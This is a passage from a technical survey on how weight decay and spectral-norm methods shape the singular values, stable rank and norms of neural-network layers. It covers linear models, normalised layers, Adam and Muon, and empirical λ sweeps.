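| close to 0 | 4, 1, 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 3.4, 0.4, 0 | 1.84, 0.63, 0 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0 | 1 |

Raising λ to 0.6 lowers a layer's spectral norm by only 8%, but it removes the smallest direction and takes the stable rank about two thirds of the way to its minimum of 1. In this model the stable rank is therefore more sensitive at first. Once only one direction remains, the stable rank stays at 1 and only the spectral norm still changes with λ.

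This depends on having two layers. For a single linear layer, the same calculation gives z = t/(1 + λ), so weight decay shrinks all the singular values by the same factor and leaves the stable rank unchanged.

The amount subtracted also depends on the inputs. The formula above assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance 1. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) solves the case in which the inputs vary by different amounts along the singular directions of T. A direction with variance d loses λ/d instead of λ, so a direction with variance 0.25 loses 4λ. If two directions have the same strength, weight decay therefore removes the one with less input variance first.

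When λ = 0, nothing determines how the two layers share the product, so one could be 100 times as large as the other. Ladewig and colleagues show that when λ is above zero, the imbalance between neighbouring layers, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, decays exponentially during training. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it falls to 37% of its starting value in about 10,000 steps. If a run stops earlier, its layer norms can still partly reflect its initial weights.

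The values of λ in the table are far larger than those commonly used. At λ = 0.0005, only directions with a singular value below 0.0005 would vanish.

### Three or more layers: sudden jumps

With more layers, the best solution can jump as λ rises. Take three layers with one weight each and a target of 4. Equal weights minimise the penalty for a given product, so the objective is

½(w³ − 4)² + (3λ/2)w²

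The objective's derivative is zero at w = 0 and wherever w⁴ − 4w + λ = 0. The objective is 8 at w = 0, and the best nonzero solution has a lower value only when λ is below 2^(4/3) ≈ 2.52.

| λ | Best weight w | Product w³ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.59 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.53 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 2.53 |
| just below 2.52 | 1.26 | 2 |
| above 2.52 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent may not find the best solution. The nonzero solution remains a local minimum until λ = 3, where w = 1, so a trained network can keep nonzero weights past λ = 2.52 if λ rises gradually. The zero solution is a local minimum for every positive λ, because near zero the penalty grows like w² while the loss falls only like w³. A network that starts close enough to zero therefore converges to zero. At λ = 0.0005 this happens only if the weights start below about 0.000125, so it rarely matters at ordinary settings.

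The threshold falls as networks get deeper. For a target of 4, Ladewig and colleagues' general formula gives 1.23 with ten layers.

Depth also strengthens the preference for few directions. Ledent and colleagues quote a theorem that the smallest sum of squared Frobenius norms for L layers with a given product is L times the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With two layers, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values. With three, a singular value of 0.5 adds twice as much to the penalty per unit as a singular value of 4. With many layers, every nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount whatever its size, so the penalty is nearly proportional to the rank.

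If T has singular values 4, 1 and 0.5, the best three-layer product loses the smallest at λ ≈ 0.16 and the next at λ ≈ 0.40. At λ = 0.6, it keeps only the largest, reduced to 3.61, whereas the best two-layer product keeps the largest two, reduced to 3.4 and 0.4.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, had already proved the overall pattern for linear networks. Linear regression shows no abrupt change as λ varies, one hidden layer gives a continuous transition, and two or more hidden layers give a jump. They saw the same transitions in nonlinear networks. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) describes five transitions in a handwritten-digit classifier, where the network learns or loses particular features.

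### Low rank without linearity

Two results extend the preference for low rank to nonlinear networks, though neither constrains a network at typical settings. In the first, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove a lower bound on the ratio of σ to the Frobenius norm, averaged over layers, at a converged solution. The bound rises with λ, and a larger ratio means a smaller stable rank. They define stable rank as the inverse of this ratio, which is the square root of the stable rank used here. For three layers and λ = 0.0005, the bound is only about 0.009. A 100 × 100 matrix always has a ratio of at least 0.1, so the bound only constrains layers of that size once λ reaches about 0.02.

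Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, make no assumption about the data or about convergence to a good solution. Their proof follows the training steps backwards:

1. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1. For a convolution, its rank is at most the number of image patches m that the kernel visits.
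2. A step of SGD with B examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most mB and multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ.
3. After n steps, the weights are the sum of a matrix of rank at most nmB and the weights from n steps ago, multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ.
4. If the size of the layer settles, the old part becomes a negligible share of the whole once n is several times 1/(ηλ).

The weight matrix, divided by its norm, therefore ends up within a distance ε of a matrix with rank at most

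m · B · ln(2/ε) / (ηλ)

Galanti and colleagues' formula has 2ηλ in the denominator because they write the penalty without the factor ½. The bound predicts a lower rank for smaller batches, larger learning rates and stronger decay, and their experiments match this. It does not depend on the layer's width, but it is loose. For fully connected layers with B = 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the rank is 7.7 million. To get a bound below the width, they had to use a width of 10,000, batches of six examples and a large decay, which gave about 7,100 for ε = 0.3.

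*Towards Better Generalization* proves the much stronger result that the weight matrix of a sufficiently trained ReLU network has approximately rank two. Galanti and colleagues also found that low rank had only a marginal effect on generalisation. Their theorem concerns the normalised matrix, so it limits the stable rank but not the spectral norm.

### Normalised layers: a balance of growth and decay

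Weight decay can shrink the weights of a scale-invariant layer (one followed by normalisation) without making the layer's function simpler. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) derives the value at which the norm of those weights settles.

The loss does not change when the weights w grow or shrink as a whole, so its gradient is perpendicular to w. A step perpendicular to w always makes w longer, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than its sides. The gradient is also inversely proportional to the length of w. If g is the length of the gradient when w has length 1, one step gives

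‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖²

The first term shrinks the weights and the second makes them grow. They balance when

‖w‖⁴ ≈ ηg²/(2λ)

With η = 0.1, g = 1 and λ = 0.0005, the Frobenius norm settles at 3.16. Multiplying λ by 16 halves it to 1.58, and the spectral norm also halves if the stable rank stays the same. The product of spectral norms over 20 layers can therefore fall by a factor of about a million, but this is not evidence that the function has become simpler.

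The weight norm takes time to reach this balance. ‖w‖⁴ approaches its final value with a time constant of 1/(4ηλ), which is 5,000 steps here and 50,000 after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the weights tend to grow or shrink across the whole network after each such cut. A norm measured at the end of training may therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule as much as on λ.

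λ can still affect the function indirectly. When the weights are smaller, a step of the same size changes their direction more. At the balance point, each step turns w by an angle of about √(2ηλ), which is 0.01 radians for the values above and 0.04 after multiplying λ by 16. *Online Normalization* calls √(2ηλ) the effective learning rate, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes the same steady state as a fixed rate of rotation. (van Laarhoven prints the effective learning rate as √(η/λ), but the derivation gives √(ηλ), so that stronger decay means faster turning.)

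Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, tested whether scale alone accounts for the benefit of weight decay. They trained image classifiers without decay, but after each epoch rescaled the weights to match the norm of a network trained with decay. This roughly reproduced the test accuracy of the network with decay. They also found that the weights of these mostly batch-normalised networks grew a lot during training on true labels and hardly at all on shuffled ones. Bartlett and colleagues found the reverse pattern in AlexNet, which had no normalisation.

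### Why one λ is not another

A reported λ is hard to interpret without the exact form of the decay. With the penalty λ‖W‖² instead of (λ/2)‖W‖², the same λ shrinks the weights twice as fast, and the ceiling for ten classes falls from 96 to 68. van Laarhoven mixes the two forms, writing the penalty as λ‖w‖² but the shrinking factor as 1 − ηλ. Some implementations multiply the weights by 1 − λ instead of 1 − ηλ, so their λ corresponds to η times the λ used here.

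These differences are only conversion factors under plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and then it matters where the decay enters. There are two versions:

- **Penalised decay** adds λw to the gradient. Adam then divides the decay along with everything else, so if the penalty is a small part of the gradient, the decay per step is about ηλ divided by the weight's typical gradient.
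- **Decoupled decay** leaves the gradient alone and multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ in a separate operation. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced it for Adam in 2017.

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0005, decoupled decay shrinks every weight by 0.00005% per step. Penalised decay shrinks a weight by the same amount if its gradients are typically about 1, but by about 0.05%, a thousand times as much, if they are typically about 0.001. No single factor therefore converts one kind of decay to the other. Multiplying the data loss by 10 also makes penalised decay ten times weaker but leaves decoupled decay unchanged.

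Bjorck and colleagues trace the practical problem to Adam's running averages, where the penalty's gradients can outweigh those of the loss. They found that decoupling did not improve final performance after enough tuning, so its main benefit may be that it makes λ easier to tune.

The form of the decay also affects how the norm of a normalised layer varies with λ. Van Laarhoven's model gives this relationship for penalised Adam. The same kind of calculation applies to decoupled Adam if the step length does not depend on the size of the weights.

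| Optimiser and decay | Norm of a normalised layer settles in proportion to | λ × 16 divides it by |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, either form | fourth root of η/λ | 2 |
| Adam, penalised | cube root of η/λ | 2.5 |
| Adam, decoupled | square root of η/λ | 4 |

Whether ordinary decay comes before or after the optimiser's step matters far less. According to *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), the order changes the result of one step by only η²λ times the update.

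### Muon: a ceiling at 1/λ

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices that replaces each update with a matrix whose singular values are all approximately 1 (those that are not zero). With decoupled decay, one step is

W_new = (1 − ηλ)W − ηU, where σ(U) ≤ 1

The spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms, so

σ(W_new) ≤ (1 − ηλ) · σ(W) + η

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

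σ(W_new) − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ) · (σ(W) − 1/λ)

Each step therefore multiplies any excess of the spectral norm over 1/λ by at most 1 − ηλ, and a norm below 1/λ stays below it. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, 1/λ is 100, and a layer that starts with a norm of 150 has a norm of at most about 118 after 5,000 steps.

The recursion holds for any loss function and any architecture. For an optimiser that moves every weight by η, the same argument gives a ceiling of h/λ, because an h × h update with entries of ±1 can have a spectral norm of h. For a 100 × 100 layer, this ceiling is 100 times higher than Muon's.

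Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that when the learning rate shrinks suitably, Muon with decoupled decay converges to a solution that minimises the original loss subject to σ(W) ≤ 1/λ. Decay here acts as a limit and not as a penalty, so if the loss has a minimum well inside the limit, a small increase in λ need not move the solution. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Sfyraki and Wang, which reaches the same constraint by treating each step as a weighted average of the current matrix, with weight 1 − ηλ, and −U/λ, a matrix at the edge of the permitted region.

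At ordinary settings the ceiling is high. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, used λ = 0.0005, which gives a ceiling of 2,000. They add that the ceiling rises to (1 + ε)/λ if errors in Muon's approximate calculation of U let σ(U) reach 1 + ε, and they stress that it limits growth without forcing the norms to be small. Without decoupled decay, this ceiling does not exist. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, note that the spectral norm then drifts upwards during training, and they attribute this mainly to growth in the lengths of the matrix's rows.

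Muon's limit can also raise the stable rank. At the solutions that Chen and colleagues describe, either the gradient is zero or W has singular value 1/λ in every direction where the gradient is nonzero. If the gradient has rank r, at least r singular values of W equal the largest one, so the stable rank is at least r. In the two-layer linear network, by contrast, a larger λ removed the weaker directions and brought the stable rank down towards 1.

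## Sweeping the regularisation strength and recording the measure

The models in the last section predict different effects of λ for different networks, so the surest way to learn how λ affects a spectral measure is to train the same network at several values of λ. Researchers have run such sweeps since 2017. The norms of individual layers usually fall as λ rises, but test error rarely follows the measure. Several sweeps also used too little weight decay to test the theory.

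### Designing the sweep

The right range for λ depends on the length of training. With plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate η, weight decay on its own leaves a fraction e^(−ηλT) of each initial weight after T steps. If the total decay ηλT is far below 1, the sweep mostly measures the initial weights and the optimiser. For η = 0.1 and 40,000 steps, λ = 0.00001 leaves 96% of an initial weight, 0.0001 leaves 67% and 0.001 leaves 2%. A reasonable grid for that run is 0, 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. With five random seeds per value, this makes 35 runs, which then go as follows:

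1. For each seed, use the same initial weights and the same order of examples at every λ. Keep the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the list of decayed parameters fixed.
2. Stop when the training loss, without the penalty, reaches a common value such as 0.01, and take all the measurements.
3. Continue to a common number of steps and take them again.
4. For each layer, record the spectral norm and the stable rank. Fold batch normalisation into the weights first.
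5. For the whole network, record the 10th percentile of the training margins, the logarithm of the product of norms divided by that margin, and the training and test errors.

The first measurement compares networks that fit the data equally well. The second is needed because a network may reach a loss of 0.01 long before weight decay has had time to affect the weights.

Strong weight decay can keep a network from ever reaching the target loss. In the three-layer example with one weight per layer, the output settles at 3.4 for λ = 0.05, so the loss stays above 0.03. Jiang and colleagues discarded networks that missed their target. Doing the same in a sweep over λ would remove the runs with the strongest decay, so it is better to keep them and report them separately.

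A result is sound only if the measure changes by more than the spread between seeds, and in the same direction at both measurement times. With seven values of λ, a measure unrelated to λ would fall from each value to the next in only one of 5,040 sweeps on average.

A measure that falls steadily as λ grows does not necessarily predict test error. Test error often falls and then rises again, because very strong weight decay stops the network from fitting the data. The measure cannot track that rise, although it may still track the generalisation gap.

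| What could imitate an effect of λ on complexity | Check |
|---|---|
| Normalised layers shrink while the function stays the same | Fold in the normalisation, or compare stable ranks |
| Strongly decayed networks fit the training data less well | Compare at a matched loss and report the training error |
| Adam rescales penalised decay | Repeat the sweep with decoupled decay |
| The learning rate falls late in training | Repeat one sweep at a constant learning rate |
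| The initial weights still dominate | Compute ηλT and measure the untrained network |

### AlexNet: too little decay to matter

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the regularisation strength λ set to 0, 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.0001. The distributions of normalised margins did not visibly move to the right as λ rose.

The decay in this sweep was very weak. At λ = 0.0001 and the step size of 0.01, decay removes a millionth of each weight per step. If each batch held 128 images, 160 epochs would be 62,500 steps, and decay alone would remove about 6% of each weight.

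Stronger decay might not have changed the normalised margins either, because shrinking every layer by the same factor does not affect them. Only a change in the shape of the weight matrices, or in how well the layers work together, could do so. The sweep therefore shows that weak decay does not change the shape much, but it did not test strong decay.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that ordinary weight decay has little effect on margins and asked whether another regulariser could improve them. They noted that researchers have developed regularisers that maximise the margin for boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers.

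### Learning curves under decay

D'Amico and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10 with three strengths of weight decay for each network. The spectral complexity had always grown during training without decay, but with decay it no longer grew steadily. A network can therefore pass through the same complexity twice, so the measure can no longer be used to tell how far training has progressed.

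The two scaling patterns still held. The test error initially fell with exponent γ₁, and the best complexity grew with exponent γ₂ as the amount of data increased. As before, the predicted exponent for the lowest error is the product γ₁γ₂.

| Network | λ | γ₁ | γ₂ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.00001 | 0.134 | 0.99 | 0.133 | 0.184 | 0.024 |
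| CNN | 0.0001 | 0.188 | 0.73 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.050 |
| CNN | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.59 | 0.163 | 0.212 | 0.033 |
| ResNet | 0.00000001 | 0.664 | 0.68 | 0.450 | 0.567 | 0.075 |
| ResNet | 0.0000001 | 0.657 | 0.93 | 0.611 | 0.550 | 0.079 |
| ResNet | 0.000001 | 0.649 | 0.41 | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.090 |
| ViT | 0.00001 | 0.0124 | 15.5 | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 0.0001 | 0.0121 | 16.3 | 0.198 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
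| ViT | 0.001 | 0.0132 | 15.6 | 0.205 | 0.176 | 0.014 |

The CNN responds most clearly to λ. Its γ₂ falls from 0.99 to 0.59, so with stronger decay the best network's complexity grows more slowly as data are added. With a fixed margin, the main term of the generalisation bound would grow like n^0.49 at the weakest decay and n^0.09 at the strongest. Nagarajan and Kolter left open whether explicit regularisation could stop the bounds from rising with more data. For this network, decay nearly does so, provided the margin does not shrink as n grows.

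The ViT's exponents barely changed, probably because of the optimiser. The CNN and the ResNet used Adam with weight decay as a penalty in the loss, while the ViT used AdamW, which decouples the decay from the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.001, AdamW's decay removes a millionth of each weight per step. With batches of 128 images, 1,000 epochs on 46,000 images would remove about 30% of each weight at the strongest setting and 0.4% at the weakest.

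The ResNet's values of λ are a thousand times smaller than the others. With stronger decay, D'Amico and colleagues had difficulty finding settings at which its test error levelled off or began to rise within their computing budget. They consider the predicted and measured exponents compatible throughout. That is too lenient for the ResNet at λ = 0.000001, where the exponents differ by 2.8 times the stated uncertainty, and all three predictions for the CNN are too low.

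### Decay, dropout and augmentation, layer by layer

The product of the layers' norms can stay constant while the individual norms change. If a regulariser multiplies the norms of the first ten layers by 1.1 and divides those of the next ten by 1.1, the product does not change.

In *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024) found such a pattern. They mainly fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, for five epochs on four image collections. They also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise complaints in tweets. For the image models, they compared six weight decay strengths from 0.00001 to 0.005, four dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.7 and ten kinds of data augmentation. They recorded the logarithm of each layer's squared spectral norm, relative to a network without regularisation.

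Weight decay lowered the norm in every layer, though less in the last one, and it lowered the norms more overall than dropout or augmentation did. Those two methods raised the norms of the shallow layers, lowered those of the deep layers and sharply cut the last layer's norm. The same pattern appeared in BERT. Jiang and colleagues had found that the product of norms was larger in networks trained with more dropout, which the growth in the shallow layers may partly explain.

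Linear regression suggests why all three methods shrink weights. Weight decay adds a constant to each eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, and the solution contains the inverse of that matrix, so larger eigenvalues mean smaller weights. Dropout adds a similar term that depends on the variance of each input. Augmentation makes the data vary more, which also raises the eigenvalues. This does not explain why shallow and deep layers should differ.

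Ba and colleagues also measured the shape of each layer's spectrum, using its entropy and the exponent of a power law fitted to its largest eigenvalues. The three kinds of regularisation did not differ significantly on these measures.

The lower norms were not associated with better accuracy on test images from the training source. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Ba and colleagues trained the model on real images from DomainNet or Office-Home and tested it on similar images and on images in other styles, such as clip art and paintings.

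| λ | DomainNet, real images | DomainNet, other styles | Office-Home, real images | Office-Home, other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.75 | 50.95 | 74.31 | 51.79 |
| 0.00001 | 93.48 | 51.09 | 75.00 | 53.22 |
| 0.00005 | 93.85 | 52.15 | 72.48 | 52.77 |
| 0.0001 | 93.23 | 54.82 | 74.77 | 52.89 |
| 0.0005 | 93.55 | 52.74 | 73.05 | 53.37 |
| 0.001 | 93.35 | 54.07 | 73.85 | 54.24 |
| 0.005 | 93.39 | 50.34 | 73.85 | 53.17 |

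Accuracy on real images moves up and down without a steady trend. On other DomainNet styles, it rises by almost 4 points at λ = 0.0001 but is below its starting value at λ = 0.005.

Some of this variation is probably noise. The DomainNet runs used 10,000 training images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001, and lasted about 1,560 steps. Weight decay that multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step would remove less than 0.01% of each weight over a run, even at λ = 0.005. An L2 penalty added to the loss could have a much larger effect under Adam. Without repeated seeds, we cannot separate an effect of λ from chance.

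### When the stable rank collapses

The largest response to λ comes from two-layer ReLU networks in *Towards Better Generalization*. One network, with 32,768 hidden units, was trained on 9,000 MNIST images with a squared-error loss to output the digit shown. Only the weight decay on its first layer varied. The stable rank of that layer fell from 600 to about 1 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 1.

The stable rank of 600 at the weak end comes from the random starting weights, because a random matrix with 32,768 rows and 784 columns has a stable rank of about 588. The learning rate falls in stages, and the total decay over the whole run is about 22.6λ. Decay removes about 0.02% of each initial weight at λ = 0.00001 and leaves less than a billionth of it at λ = 1.

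The same calculation explains the threshold in a second network, which predicted Californian house prices from eight features. The stable rank of its first layer can be at most 8 and starts at about 7.5.

| λ | Share of initial weights left by decay alone | Stable rank after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | close to full |
| 0.001 | 97% | close to full |
| 0.01 | 72% | close to full |
| 0.1 | 4% | close to 1 |
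| 1 | practically none | close to 1 |

The stable rank drops once weight decay has had time to erase the random initial weights, leaving the rank-one part that the gradients keep rebuilding. A longer run or a higher learning rate should therefore lower the λ at which this happens, so a result such as "the stable rank collapses at λ = 0.1" holds only for the training schedule used.

The networks came much closer to rank one than the theorem in the same paper guarantees, so the theorem does not explain these numbers. Under the theorem, the layer lies within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix, where B is the batch size and ε is the largest gradient norm over all batches. For the house-price network at λ = 1, B is 16 and the gradient norms reach almost 12, so the theorem allows a distance of up to about 384. For comparison, a random matrix of this size whose entries have variance 0.01 has a Frobenius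 norm of about 26.

Batch size had only a weak effect on the stable rank, whereas the rank bound of Galanti and colleagues predicts a lower rank for smaller batches.

It is less clear whether the low stable rank helped. On MNIST the generalisation gap was smallest at λ = 1, and the gap in accuracy shrank towards zero as λ rose. On the house prices the gap was smallest at λ = 0.05, but the training error was larger with decay than without it. A network that ignores its input also has almost no gap, so these results do not show that stronger decay improved the predictions. The plots also show the absolute value of the gap, which dips towards zero wherever the test error crosses below the training error, so a small gap at one λ may be such a crossing.

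### The whole spectrum, and late generalisation

The stable rank compares every singular value with the largest, so one very large value can dominate it. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, instead uses an effective rank, which is the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. It is highest when all the values are equal.

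Stable rank and the entropy of the singular values can disagree. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of 1.99, close to the minimum of 1, but its entropy is 4.48, which is 97% of the maximum for 100 values. Anyone who reports a fall in "rank" during a sweep should therefore state which measure they used.

Yunis tracked the singular values of the weight matrices in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. During training, the large singular values grew disproportionately and the effective rank of most matrices fell. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full model. Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank further in all four networks, and in some cases it also aligned the main directions of neighbouring layers.

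The link between decay, rank and test performance is most visible in "grokking", where a small network first fits its training examples but fails on new ones, then suddenly begins to generalise after much more training. Yunis reproduced this with a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo a number and with a 12-layer network on MNIST. In both, the effective rank fell as the validation loss fell. Without enough weight decay, neither fell. Yunis suggests that the network first memorises the examples and that decay then gradually removes unneeded directions.

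This process can happen without weight decay. When the transformer trained on 90% of the data, it generalised without decay and its effective rank fell at the same moment, so the rank tracked generalisation even though λ was zero.

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) studied six families of models with 150,000 to 124 million parameters and reports late generalisation in all 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without it. A change in a spectral gap preceded late generalisation each time. The gap is in the spectrum of the most recent weight updates, so this result is not evidence about the singular values of the layers.

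### Normalised layers under strong decay

In a network with normalisation, strong weight decay can shrink the weight norms until training becomes unstable. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) trained the same fully connected network on MNIST with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.003 and set λ to 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03.

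With either kind of normalisation, the training loss showed sudden spikes that grew more pronounced as λ rose. The network without normalisation did not behave this way. The norms of the normalised layers shrank towards zero, and the sharpness, the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction, rose.

The cause is the scale-invariance of the normalised layers. Multiplying the weights of such a layer by α leaves the loss unchanged but squeezes the same hills and valleys into a smaller region, so the curvature grows by 1/α². Halving the weights makes the curvature four times as large. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the sharpness exceeds 2, which turns into a lower limit on the norm of the layer:

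‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2)

Here ρ is the layer's squared norm times its curvature, a product that does not change when the layer is rescaled. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 20, the limit is 1.

Li and colleagues predict actual spikes with a similar limit, which uses the curvature along the gradient instead of the largest curvature. On MNIST, pronounced spikes occurred when a layer's norm stayed below this limit for some time. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, some layers crossed the limit more readily than others, so it can be used to identify the layer responsible for a spike.

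They also compared the paths that the networks with different λ took through weight space. A single direction accounted for 99.3% of the variation, and the solutions for larger λ lay closer along it to the point where the weights of all the normalised layers are zero. Weight decay therefore acted mostly on the layers whose weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

Li and colleagues found the same effect at larger scale, in a transformer with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. They set λ to 0, 0.5 and 1, and stronger decay produced more loss spikes. When they switched off decay for the feedforward blocks between the attention layers, the spikes became rarer and the training loss was lower. They leave open how loss spikes affect generalisation.

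### Measuring the function instead of the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem of scale in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* by measuring how much a network's output varies with its input. Their measure, geometric complexity, is the squared Frobenius norm of the derivative of the output with respect to the input, averaged over the training examples. For a single linear layer, it equals the squared Frobenius norm of the weight matrix, which is 50 for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

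They argue, with theory and experiments, that several different regularisers all keep geometric complexity low, including penalties on the size of the weights, on the spectral norms and on the sharpness of the loss. Rescaling the weights of a normalised layer doesn't change the function, so it doesn't change the geometric complexity. Doubling the last layer's weights still multiplies it by four, so a comparison between networks should divide it by the squared margin. Geometric complexity also measures the network's sensitivity only at the training examples, whereas the product of spectral norms bounds a feedforward network's sensitivity at every input.

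### Which quantity follows λ, and where the link to test error breaks

The size of individual layers follows λ most regularly. Weight decay lowered the spectral norm of every layer in Ba and colleagues' networks and shrank all the normalised layers in Li and colleagues'. The layer norm is therefore a good check that decay is acting, but a poor measure of complexity, because it also changes when the weights are merely rescaled.

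The stable rank responds later, once the total decay is large enough to erase the initial weights, but its response is harder to attribute to a change of scale. Among Jiang and colleagues' networks that differed only in weight decay, it also followed the generalisation gap better than the product of norms did.

The link to test error is weaker. In Ba and colleagues' sweep, accuracy on familiar images showed no trend as the norms fell. In the house-price network, the gap was smallest at λ = 0.05, although the stable rank was closer to 1 at larger λ.

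D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay helps mainly by changing the course of training, rather than by limiting the network's capacity, which is the textbook explanation. For image classifiers trained on the same data many times, they find that it strengthens the regularising effect of SGD noise. For language models trained on most of their data only once, overfitting is hardly an issue, and decay instead lowers the training loss and makes training more stable. Yunis cites this work for the view that the most obvious norm-based explanations of weight decay are insufficient.

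If they are right, two networks with the same spectral norms can differ in test error because decay acted on them at different stages of training. Measuring the norms only at the end of a run would miss this difference.

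## Limiting the largest singular value directly

Weight decay shrinks every singular value and also changes the course of training, so varying λ cannot show whether a small spectral norm causes good generalisation. A better test is to reduce the largest singular value directly and see whether test error falls. Since 2017, researchers have tried this on image classifiers, image generators and transformers. Accuracy often improves a little, but some regularisers that increase the largest singular value also improve it.

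### Penalty, normalisation and projection

The method in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* adds (λ/2)·σ(W)² to the loss for every layer. The gradient of this term is λσuvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the direction of Wv. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), σuvᵀ has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). Subtracting a small multiple of σuvᵀ lowers the larger singular value, 6.71, and doesn't change the smaller one, 2.24. Weight decay instead subtracts a multiple of W, which lowers both by the same percentage.

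The effect on the whole spectrum is easiest to see in a single linear layer Z that has to match a target matrix T. The layer minimises ½‖Z − T‖² plus one of the two penalties, (λ/2)‖Z‖² for weight decay or (λ/2)σ(Z)² for the spectral penalty. If T has singular values 4, 1 and 0.5, the solutions are:

| λ | Singular values with weight decay | Singular values with the spectral penalty | Stable rank with the spectral penalty |
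|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5, 0.63, 0.31 | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1, 0.25, 0.13 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0.44, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |

Weight decay keeps the stable rank at 1.08 throughout. The spectral penalty caps the largest singular values at a level that depends on both its strength λ and the data, which flattens the spectrum and raises the stable rank. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, it therefore lowers the product of the norms but tends to raise the correction factor. Because λ does not correspond to a particular norm, we have to find it by trial.

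Spectral normalisation fixes the norm instead. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced it for image generators that train two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator becomes perfect, its output no longer responds to small changes in the images, and the generator stops learning. To limit the discriminator, every layer computes with W/σ(W) in place of W, so its norm is always 1. Training still adjusts W, and the gradient it receives is

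(1/σ) · (G − a·uvᵀ)

Here G is the gradient with respect to the normalised matrix, and a is the sum of the entrywise products of G and the normalised matrix. Miyato and colleagues interpret the second term as a penalty on the top singular direction, with a strength a that adapts to the data. Dividing by σ scales all the singular values by the same factor, so the division itself does not change the stable rank. Neither the stored nor the normalised norms can be used to rank networks, because the layer's output does not depend on the scale of the stored matrix and the product of the normalised norms is 1 for every network.

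Miyato and colleagues' method has no regularisation strength to choose. They also tried adding a trainable scale to each layer, which improved the generated images. For convolutions, they normalised the reshaped kernel, so the true spectral norm of a layer with 3 × 3 windows can be as high as 3.

The third method is a ceiling. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, take an ordinary training step and then replace each matrix by

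W / max(1, σ(W)/c)

The method leaves a matrix unchanged if its spectral norm is below c, and otherwise scales it down until the norm equals c. The ceiling c, also written λ, is the only hyperparameter. A plain feedforward network with L layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most c^L.

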